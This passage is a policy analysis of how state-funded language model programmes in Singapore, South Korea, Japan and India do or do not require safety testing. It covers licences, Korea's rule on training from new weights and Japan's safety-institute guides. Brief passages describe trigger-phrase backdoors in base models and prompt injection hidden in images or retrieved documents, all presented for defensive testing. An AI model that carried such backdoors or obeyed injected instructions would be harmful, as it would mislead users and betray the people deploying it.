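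The licence is the most reliable way to pass duties down this chain. Google's use restrictions also apply to derivatives of Gemma, as Meta's do to derivatives of Llama, so an Indonesian company that builds on a Gemma version of SEA-LION must follow them even if it never deals with Google. But these restrictions don't require AI Singapore or GoTo to measure whether further training weakened the model's refusals.

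The safety terms on a SEA-LION model also depend on which base model AI Singapore chooses. The SEA-LION team says on its GitHub page that it uses the MIT licence where it can and otherwise follows the terms of the base model. The MIT licence has no list of prohibited uses. A company that starts from the Qwen version of v4.5 has to do little more than keep a copyright notice, so the move from Gemma to Qwen makes the models easier to adopt but removes the few safety terms that came with Gemma. NVIDIA's licence for Nemotron is also permissive. NVIDIA warns that the model may produce harmful, biased or toxic text, but doesn't require anyone to test for it.

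Collaboration agreements could do more, for example by requiring both sides to share safety findings. MDDI cited GoTo's work with SEA-LION in parliament but didn't mention any such agreement. Without that requirement, GoTo could discover that its model gives dangerous answers in Sundanese and have no duty to tell AI Singapore, whose other users might have the same problem.

AI Singapore therefore relies on custom to pass on its advice to do safety tuning. It prints the advice on the model card, and the next developer can copy it, follow it or ignore it. Later copies of a model may also lack a full card. AI Singapore published one with its own compressed copy of the Gemma-based v4 model, and that *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-NVFP4* (2025) reports that compression reduced performance by less than 0.5%. A private user's compressed copy, malcolmchan's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-OV-4bit*,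 has an empty description. Its page on Hugging Face, the hosting site, still shows that the model derives from Gemma 3 through SEA-LION, so visitors can follow the links back to AI Singapore's advice. But people had downloaded the copy 74 times in a month, and some of them probably never followed those links.

AI Singapore could add safety conditions to SEA-LION's licence, such as requiring anyone who publishes a derivative to report a safety score. Developers could easily avoid these conditions by building on a different model. GoTo built its October 2026 model directly on Google's Gemma 3, so conditions on SEA-LION would not have applied to it.

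## South Korea: a rule on where the model comes from

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT requires every team in its Independent AI Foundation Model project to start from newly initialised weights, which are essentially random numbers that carry nothing over from an earlier model. A team that adapted a foreign model, as GoTo and AI Singapore do, could not win. In January 2026 the ministry removed Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known AI developers, for reusing weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry is clearly willing to enforce a technical condition even if it loses a strong team. But the condition concerns where a model comes from, so a model trained from scratch would satisfy it even if it gave instructions for making nerve gas to anyone who asked.

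### What the teams had to build

The ministry opened the competition on 20 June 2025. It wanted a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models, and it offered more than 1,000 GPUs and help paying researchers recruited abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches 'National AI Team' Recruitment*. Fifteen consortia entered, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. Kan and colleagues report that the state also spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts, and that the teams shared most of it.

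According to Digital Today, the ministry's guidance called for a domestic model whose developer carries out every step from design to pre-training, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Because the weights must be new, the rule also excludes models made by continuing to pre-train a foreign model, a method that Japan's GENIAC program supports.

Teams may still use foreign open-source code and borrow a foreign architecture, the plan for how a model's layers connect. An architecture has no learned behaviour until a team trains it. An industry representative quoted anonymously in The Asia Business Daily's *[The National AI Team Trapped by the Independence Dilemma] "Reference Allowed* thought that all five teams had started from Chinese architectures, some with few changes.

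### Why Naver Cloud lost its place

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert review for 35 and user testing for 25. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry had planned to drop one team, and it dropped NC AI, which finished last. Naver scored well enough to continue, but the ministry removed it as well.

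Naver's model accepts images and sound as well as text. It uses encoders, separate networks that turn a picture or a recording into numbers the language model can process. Naver took the weights of its encoders from Qwen and kept them frozen, so its own training never changed them. Naver disclosed this in its technical report.

Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, explained the decision at a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He accepted that developers commonly use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had used the weights unchanged when the project required teams to do the training themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

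Naver replied that it had its own encoders, that the borrowed ones were a minor part of the system, and that it could replace them at any time. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), the ministry excluded this explanation from the assessment because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. Ryu added that, as far as he knew, Naver had never asked beforehand whether it could use the encoders, even though the guidelines gave examples and officials had explained the rule at information sessions.

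Many in the industry complained that the rule had been unclear. Kan and colleagues agree, and report that the government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that foreign architectures were acceptable but that even auxiliary components needed new weights. The ministry partly conceded the point by promising more detailed guidelines and a score that would vary with how much of the training a team did itself. Still, Naver took a fairly obvious risk by using another developer's frozen weights when the call said "from scratch", and it could have asked whether this was allowed.

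The ministry then invited applications for the empty place. Late in January a senior official said that applicants could use open models as long as they proved their own development work, for example with loss logs, which record how a model's prediction error falls during training. A model with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so its error starts near the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or about 11.9 for the 150,000 tokens that LG uses. A model that begins with trained weights starts far lower. Reviewers can therefore check a claim about origin against a record that the team produces anyway, whereas a record of harmful behaviour exists only if the team decides to run tests.

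Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 employees, won the place in February.

### Technical, policy and ethical independence

The ministry said it judged originality from technical, policy and ethical perspectives. The Korea Times describes the technical part as training the whole model from scratch, with the team's own architecture, data and learning process. From the policy and ethical perspectives, the team must control the model free of outside licensing constraints, be transparent, and comply with open-source licences. Preventing harm is not among these requirements, although the word "ethical" might suggest it.

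Reviewers had criticised Upstage and SK Telecom for how they acknowledged the work they drew on. At the briefing, Ryu called this a shortcoming in ethical standards, not a technical defect that would decide whether a team passed. He used "ethical" in roughly the sense it has in a university's plagiarism rules, and the ministry's explanation did not cover what a model tells its users.

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that a country has no need to insist on training from scratch if it has the right to modify and operate a model independently. Naver would presumably have met that standard, since the ministry agreed that Naver's encoders raised no licensing problem. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defended the decision, arguing that the state wants to use these models in core national infrastructure, where it should not depend on foreign technology.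 Use in infrastructure is also a good reason to test how a model fails, but neither professor is quoted on that.

### Safety tests in the first round

Safety was a small part of the first evaluation. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, ran tests worth 10 of the 40 benchmark points, covering mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety. If the five subjects counted equally, safety was worth two of the evaluation's 100 points. LG and SK Telecom shared the top NIA score of 9.2, so neither can have lost more than 0.8 points on safety. The published results don't separate safety from the other subjects, and press accounts mention no minimum safety score, though the ministry's call, its agreements with the teams or NIA's test specifications could contain one.

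Naver's removal had nothing to do with these tests. They might have contributed to NC AI's removal, because every benchmark point counted towards its total, but Digital Today reports only that the company missed the benchmark threshold.

LG also tested K-EXAONE, its own first-round entry. 박 reports in *LG, 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 'K-엑사원' 공개…세계 순위 7위 진입* that LG's internal AI ethics committee checked the model's safety and reliability. On KGC-SAFETY, an index LG designed to reflect Korean circumstances, K-EXAONE averaged 97.83 points across four areas, compared with 92.48 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and 66.15 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B.

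LG wrote the test and built the winning model, so that model's score is weak evidence. The gap between the two foreign models is more informative, because LG had less reason to favour one over the other. It suggests that a Korean team would have a lot to correct if it started from Qwen and much less if it started from GPT-OSS, but a rule against all foreign weights bars both.

The Korean AI Safety Institute, which the ministry also oversees, is the obvious choice to run an outside test. In December 2025 the ministry published the institute's first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, both more than a year old by then. Kakao had applied to the national project and been rejected. By August 2026 the institute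 had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The competitors' models may be among the 42, but Money Today mentions published results only for Kanana, and the accounts of the competition don't mention the institute taking part in the scoring.

### The August evaluation

The ministry kept the 40-35-25 split for the second round but changed what went into it, according to 서울신문's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026).

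| Part | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, 40 points | 13 widely used tests (20), NIA tests (10), a target specific to each team (10) | Nine difficult tests from Artificial Analysis, a private evaluation company (25), NIA tests (15) |
| Expert review, 35 points | Ten outside specialists read technical reports and training logs | Ten specialists assess plans for industrial use and wider contribution |
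| User testing, 25 points | 49 specialist users | 49 specialist users and 185 members of the public |

On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. This surprised many people because Motif had the best benchmark score, but Kan and colleagues report that it came last in the other two parts, expert review and user testing. Based on the ministry's figures for the gap between first and fourth place in each part, Motif therefore finished 4.0 points ahead of the weakest team on benchmarks, but 2.4 behind the best in expert review and 5.0 behind the best in user testing.

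정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*, quotes Ryu as saying that Motif did worse than the others on usability, which carried considerable weight. Safety is unlikely to explain its elimination, because any safety questions in NIA's tests would have counted towards the benchmark part, which Motif won. Kan and colleagues also heard that reviewers worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology overseas, another concern about control.

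Reviewers credited LG with managing its model's risks, which is the clearest sign that safety earned any team points in August. But it was one of several strengths they mentioned, and only 2.4 points separated the best and worst teams in expert review. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* describes LG's new model, K-EXAONE 2.0, as strong in reliability and safety, and cites its ninth place worldwide on a measure of how well models avoid hallucination, meaning confident false statements. Avoiding such statements is valuable in a court or a clinic, but the measure can't replace a test of refusals, because a model that never invents a fact could still give accurate instructions for making a poison.

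According to Seoul Shinmun (서울신문), the user tests, which involved 185 ordinary people, assessed how usable and useful the models were. They could also have produced some evidence about harm, since ordinary people are likely to try things that engineers don't. Kan and colleagues complain that outsiders don't know which tasks the users tried, and that the users knew whose model they were testing.

After the result, critics demanded Motif's detailed scores. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reports that the ministry released the full second-round results and said it had set the criteria in consultation with all four teams, none of which disagreed. The ministry also said it revises the criteria every six months because AI advances quickly. It could therefore add a minimum safety score to the third evaluation within its usual practice, provided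 it told the teams early enough.

That evaluation should cut the three remaining teams to two in early 2027. Meanwhile, each team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from 768, at a cost of roughly 40 billion won per team for six months. A red-teaming exercise costing 400 million won would add 1% to that cost. The project's design may change before the evaluation, though. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) reports that the ministry has become sceptical of dividing its chips among several teams and might concentrate on a single large model. The ministry has said only that it is discussing a new form of support with other departments.

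### What a model's origin reveals about its safety

The best safety argument for the Korean rule is that a team starting from random weights doesn't inherit behaviour hidden in another developer's model. A developer can train a model to act normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and then to write insecure code or give false answers. A team that downloads the model can't detect this behaviour by reading its billions of weights. Ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the phrase, and further training may not remove it. Starting from random weights also avoids inheriting less sinister habits, such as the political refusals that Shisa.AI tried to remove for GENIAC's prize.

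Naver's encoders are a weak example of this danger. An encoder with a hidden fault could misread certain images, and because the weights were frozen, Naver's training couldn't have corrected the encoder itself. But Naver trained the language model, which writes the answers and mostly determines whether the system refuses a dangerous request.

A model with new weights can also pick up the behaviour from its training data, for example from sample answers written by a foreign model. The developers of Swallow and SEA-LION both used such answers. Ryu said that teams should rebuild their weights with data they had secured independently, but it isn't clear whether text written by a foreign model would qualify. SK Telecom works with Nvidia on training data as well as infrastructure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge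 Ahead?*, and the ministry kept the company in the competition.

| Risk | What new weights change | What is left to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour in a base model | The team inherits none | Behaviour learned from bad or manipulated data |
| Withdrawal of a base model's licence | No base licence to lose | Licences for data and software |
| Dependence on a foreign supplier | The team can build the next version itself | Dependence on foreign chips |
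| Harmful answers | Nothing | The team must train refusals and test them |
| Bias | The team avoids the base model's bias | Bias in the team's own data |
| Misuse | Nothing | Anyone can modify published weights |

The argument about supply has become stronger since the project began. In 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Asia Business Daily's *[Global AI Battleground Korea] ④Urgent Need for K-AI* warns that a country whose administration, defence or banks run on foreign AI could lose access to data, stop receiving updates or face much higher prices. Most of these dangers come from using a supplier's model over the internet. A team that downloads open weights avoids them but still depends on the supplier for the next version. The Korean rule addresses that dependence, but the teams still train on Nvidia's chips, and Kan and colleagues doubt that South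 Korea can produce a competitive alternative to them soon.

None of this makes a model less likely to answer a harmful request. A model that starts from random weights has no dangerous knowledge at first, but it picks up that knowledge from the same kinds of web pages, textbooks and code that every other developer uses. Like Sarvam with its later models, the team has no inherited refusals or published faults to start from. It has to do all the safety work itself, with about six months between evaluations, in a competition that rewards almost everything else more than safety.

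Bias could even become more uniform, because the state bought a common stock of Korean books, news and broadcasts for all the teams. If the news archive describes migrants mainly in crime reports, for instance, every funded model may learn to associate migrants with crime, and a public office couldn't avoid this bias by switching from one national model to another. Since the state pays for the archive, it could have someone check it for such patterns before any team trains on it, and the teams wouldn't have to repeat that safety work.

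Misuse is harder to control because all four second-round teams published their weights. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) compares their licences. LG and SK Telecom use Apache 2.0. Upstage also permits commercial use but requires derivatives to carry the name "Solar", much as Meta does with "Llama". Motif forbids commercial use without written permission, which would deter companies but do little to stop criminals. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing a model after publication is too late to prevent some kinds of harm.

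The government also uses these models in its administrative network and to review research budgets, according to OhmyNews. In June 2026 the ministry was planning to launch "AI for All" within the year, a chatbot service based on domestic models and open to anyone in the country. Its users will presumably include teenagers and people in distress, for whom the chatbot's answers matter much more than the origin of its weights.

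### What the AI Basic Act adds

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to developers whether or not they take public money. Article 32 requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These requirements are much closer to a safety condition than anything the ministry has said about originality.

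The competing models are probably too small to reach the act's threshold, which the implementing decree sets at 10²⁶ operations, counting all the arithmetic used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion at a time. If LG trained it on 15 trillion tokens, as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, the total would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. LG may have used more text, and later stages of training add to the total, but the model would need about 450 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach the threshold.

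The act's other duties depend on how a company uses AI. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must also manage risks, protect users and ensure human oversight. These duties could apply to a hospital service built on K-EXAONE, but they don't require LG to red-team the model before publishing it. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, less than a thousandth of what the state spends on chips for one team in six months.

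The ministry that administers the act also runs the competition. So it could copy the duties in Article 32 into its agreements with the teams and leave out the compute threshold, without waiting for parliament to amend the law.

South Korea would still need a way to examine models before release. Money Today reports that the country has no legal or institutional channel for this, and that the ministry did not say whether it would introduce a system like the American one. Copying the American approach might not help, because the terms discussed at a White House meeting on 4 August 2026 would have exempted all four models in the Korean competition. Participants discussed giving government testers access to the most advanced closed models for up to 30 days before release, and leaving open-weight models out.

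## How safety institutes' guidance reaches funded models

Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea all have an AI safety institute, a public body that develops safety tests and guidance. The guidance is voluntary, so it affects a funded model only if the developer chooses to follow it or someone with power over the developer requires it. Japan's institute has published detailed guides and free software for applying them, but neither of GENIAC's last two application guides makes using them a condition of eligibility or a scored criterion.

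### Four ways to make guidance binding

A funder can name the guidance in its call for proposals or in its agreement with the grantee. A clause such as "the grantee shall test the model under the national institute's guide and submit the results" would make the relevant parts of the guide binding on the grantee. The funder would have to specify the edition. Japan's institute revised its evaluation guide in July 2026, just as that year's GENIAC projects could begin, so the funder and grantee could easily have been referring to different editions.

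Reviewers can also give an applicant marks for promising to follow the guidance, but the winner has to keep that promise only if the funder writes it into the funding agreement.

A public buyer can require developers to follow the guidance later, when it purchases a model. If city offices refuse to buy a chatbot without a red-teaming report, a developer that hopes to sell to them will start preparing one while its grant is still running. Such requirements also influence developers that never had a grant, but they don't affect models that people download for free.

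Finally, the institute can test the model itself, and it needs no permission if the weights are public. A bad result might embarrass the grantee into fixing the model, but the funder has to act on the result only if the funding agreement makes payment depend on the test.

| Country | Named in a call or agreement | Scored by reviewers | Required by a public buyer | Tested by the institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
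| Japan | Only in the GENIAC-PRIZE, which takes examples of risks from the AI Guidelines for Business | No such item in 2025 or 2026 | No contract found | No published test of a GENIAC model found |
| India | "Ethical AI guidelines", without a title | Yes, within the ethics criterion | The Navy wants red-teaming but doesn't specify the tests | None found |
| Singapore | IMDA's programme page names no required test | SEA-LION has no outside applicants to score | None found | SEA-LION seems to have taken part in a government red-teaming event |
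| South Korea | None found | Another agency's tests include safety | None found | Yes, but the only published results found are for a model outside the competition |

### What Japanese law leaves voluntary

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to the annual report of the country's AI Safety Institute, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (AISI Japan, 2026). 鶴岡 (2025), a METI official, describes it in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* as a law that promotes AI while dealing with its risks. The act requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and advise businesses. Businesses must cooperate with government measures. The act doesn't prescribe safety tests or set fines for developers that don't run them.

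The duty to cooperate could still matter, because a grantee would find it awkward to refuse if an official asked it to let the institute test its model. But a grant term would be stronger, because NEDO could withhold money from a team that refused.

The AI Guidelines for Business apply the same approach in more detail. Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) reports that METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The guidelines contain ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI. Under the guidelines, developers should also explain how to use a model safely, train it on suitable data and inform the companies that build on it. 鶴岡 stresses that businesses should do all this on their own initiative. In *AISIの活動紹介* (2026), the institute's director,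 村上, calls the policy soft law and describes it as a way to remove obstacles to the use of AI.

METI could make the guidelines binding on GENIAC's grantees without another ministry's agreement, because it sets the programme's policy and runs the committee that revises the guidelines jointly with the institute. For now, the state mainly tries to make the guidelines better known. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has a budget of 40 million yen for studying, revising and publicising them, compared with about 10 billion yen for each GENIAC call.

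### The Japanese institute's two guides

AISI Japan turns these principles into questions that a tester can answer. Its current evaluation guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版）* (7 July 2026), is for people who manage the development or supply of AI systems and for executives responsible for safety. It focuses on systems built around a large language model, so it wouldn't suit every GENIAC project.

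The questions fall under ten perspectives: harmful output, false information and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. In July 2026 AISI Japan added two more for agents, which plan and act through other software. According to its summary, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド（第1.20版） 概要* (2026), the institute worked from more than 200 descriptions of risks in 34 documents.

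Some of the questions are specific. For harmful output, the tester asks for information useful in terrorism or in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and checks whether the system refuses. For fairness, the tester changes a personal attribute that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes. For systems that accept images, the tester hides instructions as text in a picture. An intruder might try the same thing on Asilla's security cameras by wearing a T-shirt with instructions printed on it.

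The institute's guide doesn't set pass marks. For toxicity, for example, the developer computes a score and decides whether it indicates a problem. This makes sense for a guide that has to serve hospitals as well as game companies. A funder that copied it into a grant agreement would have to add its own thresholds or settle for a report of the results.

AISI Japan expects developers to do most of the testing themselves, starting with the people who work on the system. It also recommends testing by experts from inside or outside the organisation who did not help build the system, for a more objective view. It considers third-party testing a useful supplement that is still spreading, though some Japanese companies already offer it.

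The developer first checks the training and fine-tuning data, then the model's answers, then the complete system with its filters and databases. The institute asks for testing to be repeated throughout development, supply and use, at appropriate times and within reasonable limits. This leaves the schedule to the developer, so a funder that wanted results before the final payment would need to set a date.

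AISI Japan has a separate guide to red-teaming. The current edition is from March 2025, and the guide's official page explains that the institute expanded it after attacking a trial system that looks up documents before answering. Testers have to attack the system in its real setting, not just discuss possible attacks on paper. AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety (Version 1.10) Summary* (2025) divides the work into planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting and developing improvement plans. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド（第1.10版） 別紙* (2025) includes sample records, such as a set of risk and attack scenarios with their results, a report on the exercise and a final report. A funder could ask for these documents, although 村上 describes the guide as something for businesses to consult.

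Developers can base their tests on a tool the institute released in September 2025, along with its source code and data sets. All of it is free to use and modify.

### Models built on another developer's base

Several of the evaluation guide's questions apply to models adapted from another developer's base, though none of its six chapters discusses such models specifically. The institute says developers should check fine-tuning data, and under verifiability it asks whether model cards, logs or specifications show how a model was developed. A model card that named the foreign base would help to answer that question. For agents, the institute also suggests listing every component and using digital signatures to confirm that each is genuine.

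Working out who should test what is harder. AISI Japan divides testing between the developer, who trains the model, and the provider, who builds it into a service. A model that Alibaba trained and a Japanese company trained further has two developers, and the guide doesn't divide testing between them. *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイドのご紹介* (2025), AISI Japan's introduction for newcomers, discusses companies that use AI from open-source projects or commercial suppliers, but it treats them as providers, even though a GENIAC team that changes the weights is doing a developer's work.

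The questions on data quality assume that the developer can examine the training data. A Japanese team can do this for the text it adds, but probably not for the trillions of tokens behind the foreign base model. The team could answer "yes" to every question about its own data and still be building on a base model that had already learned something harmful.

The guide also omits the most useful test for a derivative model, in which the developer asks it the same questions before and after further training. Developers should run this test because a drop in refusals shows what the training damaged. A careful team might infer the comparison from the institute's recommendation to test repeatedly.

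Red-teaming depends less on a model's origin, since testers attack the finished system regardless of who trained its first version. The institute's security staff clearly know that a model can arrive with faults, as 村上's diagram of attacks on AI systems includes a pre-trained model, model poisoning and attacks through fine-tuning.

### An invented grantee follows the guides

Suppose a small company in Fukuoka receives GENIAC support in 2026. It downloads a foreign assistant model with 8 billion parameters, continues pre-training it on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, and fine-tunes it to answer residents' questions for city offices. The company and its results are invented.

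The team first records the foreign model's version, licence and published test results. It also notes what it can't find out, such as which web pages the original developer trained it on.

Next the team checks the Japanese text. At 100 billion tokens it is too long to read, so the team runs filters over all of it to find personal details, abuse and instructions useful to criminals, and two employees read 2,000 passages chosen at random. They notice that most passages about foreign residents come from crime reports, so they add text from community newsletters and school websites.

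Before training, the team gives the foreign model 500 harmful requests in Japanese, and it refuses 440 (88%). After training, the new model refuses only 390 (78%). Chance could move each figure by a few points in a sample of this size, but a ten-point fall is very probably real. The team would have missed the fall if it had followed the guide literally and tested only the new model.

The team adds refusal examples to the fine-tuning data and repeats the test. It also asks the model 200 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to dispose of old kerosene, because a model that refuses everything would be useless to a city office. A task force of companies working on the institute's testing tool similarly warns, in AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026), against AI that is safe but so inconvenient that nobody wants it.

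The team bases other tests on the guide's remaining perspectives. It sends the model 300 pairs of questions about nursery places, identical except for the parent's nationality, and compares the answers. It asks the model for private people's addresses. It also rewords questions and adds typing errors to check whether the model's answers contradict each other.

The company then connects the model to a city's documents and tests the whole service. A model that did well when tested alone may now quote an outdated rule or open a file that residents shouldn't see.

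For red-teaming, the company hires two outside testers. One poses as a city employee who needs a neighbour's tax record. The other hides an instruction in a document that the service will look up. The testers record each attack and its result. The company fixes what it can, then has them try again. An executive who did not build the model reads the final report and decides whether to release the model.

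After release, the company keeps records of complaints and repeats the main tests whenever it changes the model. The institute has a separate publication on responding to AI incidents, based on the assumption that some will happen however careful the developer is.

| Step | Who does it | Record | Does a funding document compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the foreign model and its known faults | Development team | Entry in the model card | No safety duty found. The team must respect intellectual property, and may have to answer officials' questions about the model |
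| Check the added text | Development team | Data card with sources | No safety duty found. The team must respect intellectual property |
| Compare refusals before and after training | Development team | Both sets of answers and scores | None found |
| Test harmful output, fairness, privacy and robustness | Development team, ideally with colleagues from another department | Test questions, logs and scores | None found |
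| Test the complete service | The company as provider, with the city | Logs and access settings | None found |
| Red-team the service | Outside testers | Scenarios, results and final report | None found |
| Correct faults and decide on release | Development team and an executive | Improvement plan and signed decision | None found |
| Publish the safety results | The company | Model card | None found. Sharing know-how doesn't require a model card |
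| Monitor and test again | The company and the city | Incident log and new scores | None found |

The last column is based on METI's notice, NEDO's application guides for 2025 and 2026, and the published part of the 2024 research plan. The company's award documents or the city's contract could add any of these steps. The contract may be the more likely place, because the city would have to deal with residents who got bad answers.

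### How close Japan's institute is to the funded models

AISI Japan can't yet test many models. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, including part-timers, compared with roughly 200 at its British counterpart. It aims to carry out evaluations itself in the future. It plans to use its new testing facilities to study the misuse of the most capable models, so an 8-billion-parameter model for city offices would probably have to wait for testing.

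The institute may grow quickly. The prime minister called in December 2025 for a staff of 200, and Murakami expects about 60 as a next step. Hiring will be difficult because AI specialists are scarce and civil service pay is limited. The staff also belong to several organisations with different rules on handling information, which could slow work on a company's unreleased model.

The institute already knows many of the people who build national models. It has partnership agreements with the National Institute of Informatics, which built LLM-jp-4, and with AIST, which helped build Swallow. 関根 belongs to both the safety institute and the language-model centre at the National Institute of Informatics. In *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト* (2025), he presented a project to build a shared Japanese safety benchmark, in which developers help decide what to measure. The working groups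 spent the following months on the benchmark's design and sample data.

SB Intuitions and NTT, which both develop Japanese language models, belong to the task force on the testing tool. They discussed the tool's shortcomings and possible improvements, but this doesn't show that anyone has run it on their models. AISI Japan reports no test of LLM-jp-4, Swallow or any GENIAC model. It reports a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, an American company, but no similar agreement with a GENIAC grantee.

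If the benchmark succeeds, NEDO might not have to choose safety tests itself. 村上 wants the benchmark to become the basis of the institute's own evaluations. NEDO could then ask every team with a Japanese chatbot to run the same questions. Because the developers helped write the test, they would have little reason to object that it was foreign to them, but they might also be tempted to leave out questions their models answer badly.

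### NEDO's research on AI safety

In addition to funding GENIAC, NEDO funds safety research. It commissioned Citadel AI, which sells AI testing tools, to work on a project that combines safety standards with the technology for checking them. The project's aims include a general measure of safety, test methods for AI used in daily life, and material for international standards.

Citadel AI interviewed 28 companies that were well advanced in using generative AI. The companies found it easy to build a demonstration but hard to turn it into a dependable service. They typically complained that safety teams were small, that checking everything by hand was unrealistic, and that nobody knew how much testing was enough. Citadel AI concluded that general-purpose measures are difficult to design because each use needs different ones. It is therefore building its own AI agent and publishing the whole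 process, along with the test data and the measures it chose.

That conclusion favours letting each GENIAC applicant name its own risks and tests over writing one safety clause for all projects.

Related research at AIST concerns physical settings more than conversation. 鶴岡 describes work on AI that watches over people in care, on robots that work beside people, and on robots that move around a city when their radio link fails. Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), which appears to be a translated copy of a NEDO announcement, describes the first guidelines and test protocols, which are meant to help businesses identify an AI system's risks and choose countermeasures. The robotics work will be of little use to a team whose model only writes text, but the tools for checking data and models separately might help.

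Neither METI nor Citadel AI mentions a duty for GENIAC's grantees to use the results. Some companies have their own rules. Citadel AI cites as a good example those of Preferred Networks, which develops PLaMo and receives GENIAC support for a collection of 3D data on buildings. These rules are evidence that a grantee can take safety seriously without a grant condition, but not that the grant led it to do so.

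### India

The IndiaAI Safety Institute was still a plan when the call for models opened, so applicants had no guidance from it. The India AI Governance Guidelines also came too late for at least 12 teams. The guidelines are voluntary and rely mostly on existing law. They could still apply to teams selected later, or to earlier teams whose agreements IndiaAI has yet to renegotiate, but only if IndiaAI writes them into the agreements.

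The guidelines offer more principle than practical instruction on adapted models. They favour dividing responsibility according to what each party does and how much risk it creates. For Sarvam-M, Sarvam would be answerable for the fine-tuning and Mistral for the base model. But the guidelines include no instruction to compare Sarvam-M's answers to harmful requests in Hindi with the base model's.

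Nothing in the parliamentary answers suggests that the institute has tested any of the 20 selected models. 村上 counts ten members in the international network of safety institutes, including Japan, Singapore and South Korea but not India. The network did meet in India during the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

IndiaAI could nevertheless act faster than Japan. In its call, it already asks applicants to adhere to "ethical AI guidelines", so in the next one it would only have to name a document and say which parts they must follow.

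### Singapore

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of Nanyang Technological University, where an existing centre for digital trust took on the role in May 2024. 村上 credits it with providing tools for testing language models. The country's best-known tools come from the AI Verify programme. One, also called AI Verify, helps companies check AI systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Another, Project Moonshot, tests language models and is open source, so AI Singapore, GoTo or a bank could run it on a SEA-LION model without needing permission.

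A testing tool like Moonshot doesn't need special rules for derivative models, because it sends a model questions and scores the answers. A developer could run it on Qwen and then on the SEA-LION version built from Qwen, and the difference in scores would show what AI Singapore's training had changed. But the developer has to choose to do this, and AI Singapore's latest publications don't mention Moonshot.

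IMDA is well placed to require it because the agency leads the national language model programme and has also written a governance framework for AI agents, which AISI Japan recommends to Japanese companies. Singapore's safety guidance visibly influenced the Japanese institute's evaluation guide, which was written in consultation with Moonshot and two earlier Singaporean documents. The guidance's effect on the model that Singapore itself funds is hard to see.

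The Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge may be a rare case of a state testing a national model it funded. IMDA organises the challenge, in which people from several countries attack language models, and SEA-LION appears to have been one of four models in the first round, in late 2024. That round concentrated on cultural bias and tested an early version of SEA-LION, and AI Singapore has changed base models several times since. Japan's institute joined the January 2026 challenge with private Japanese security companies, so it now has some experience that it could use to test Japanese models.

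### South Korea

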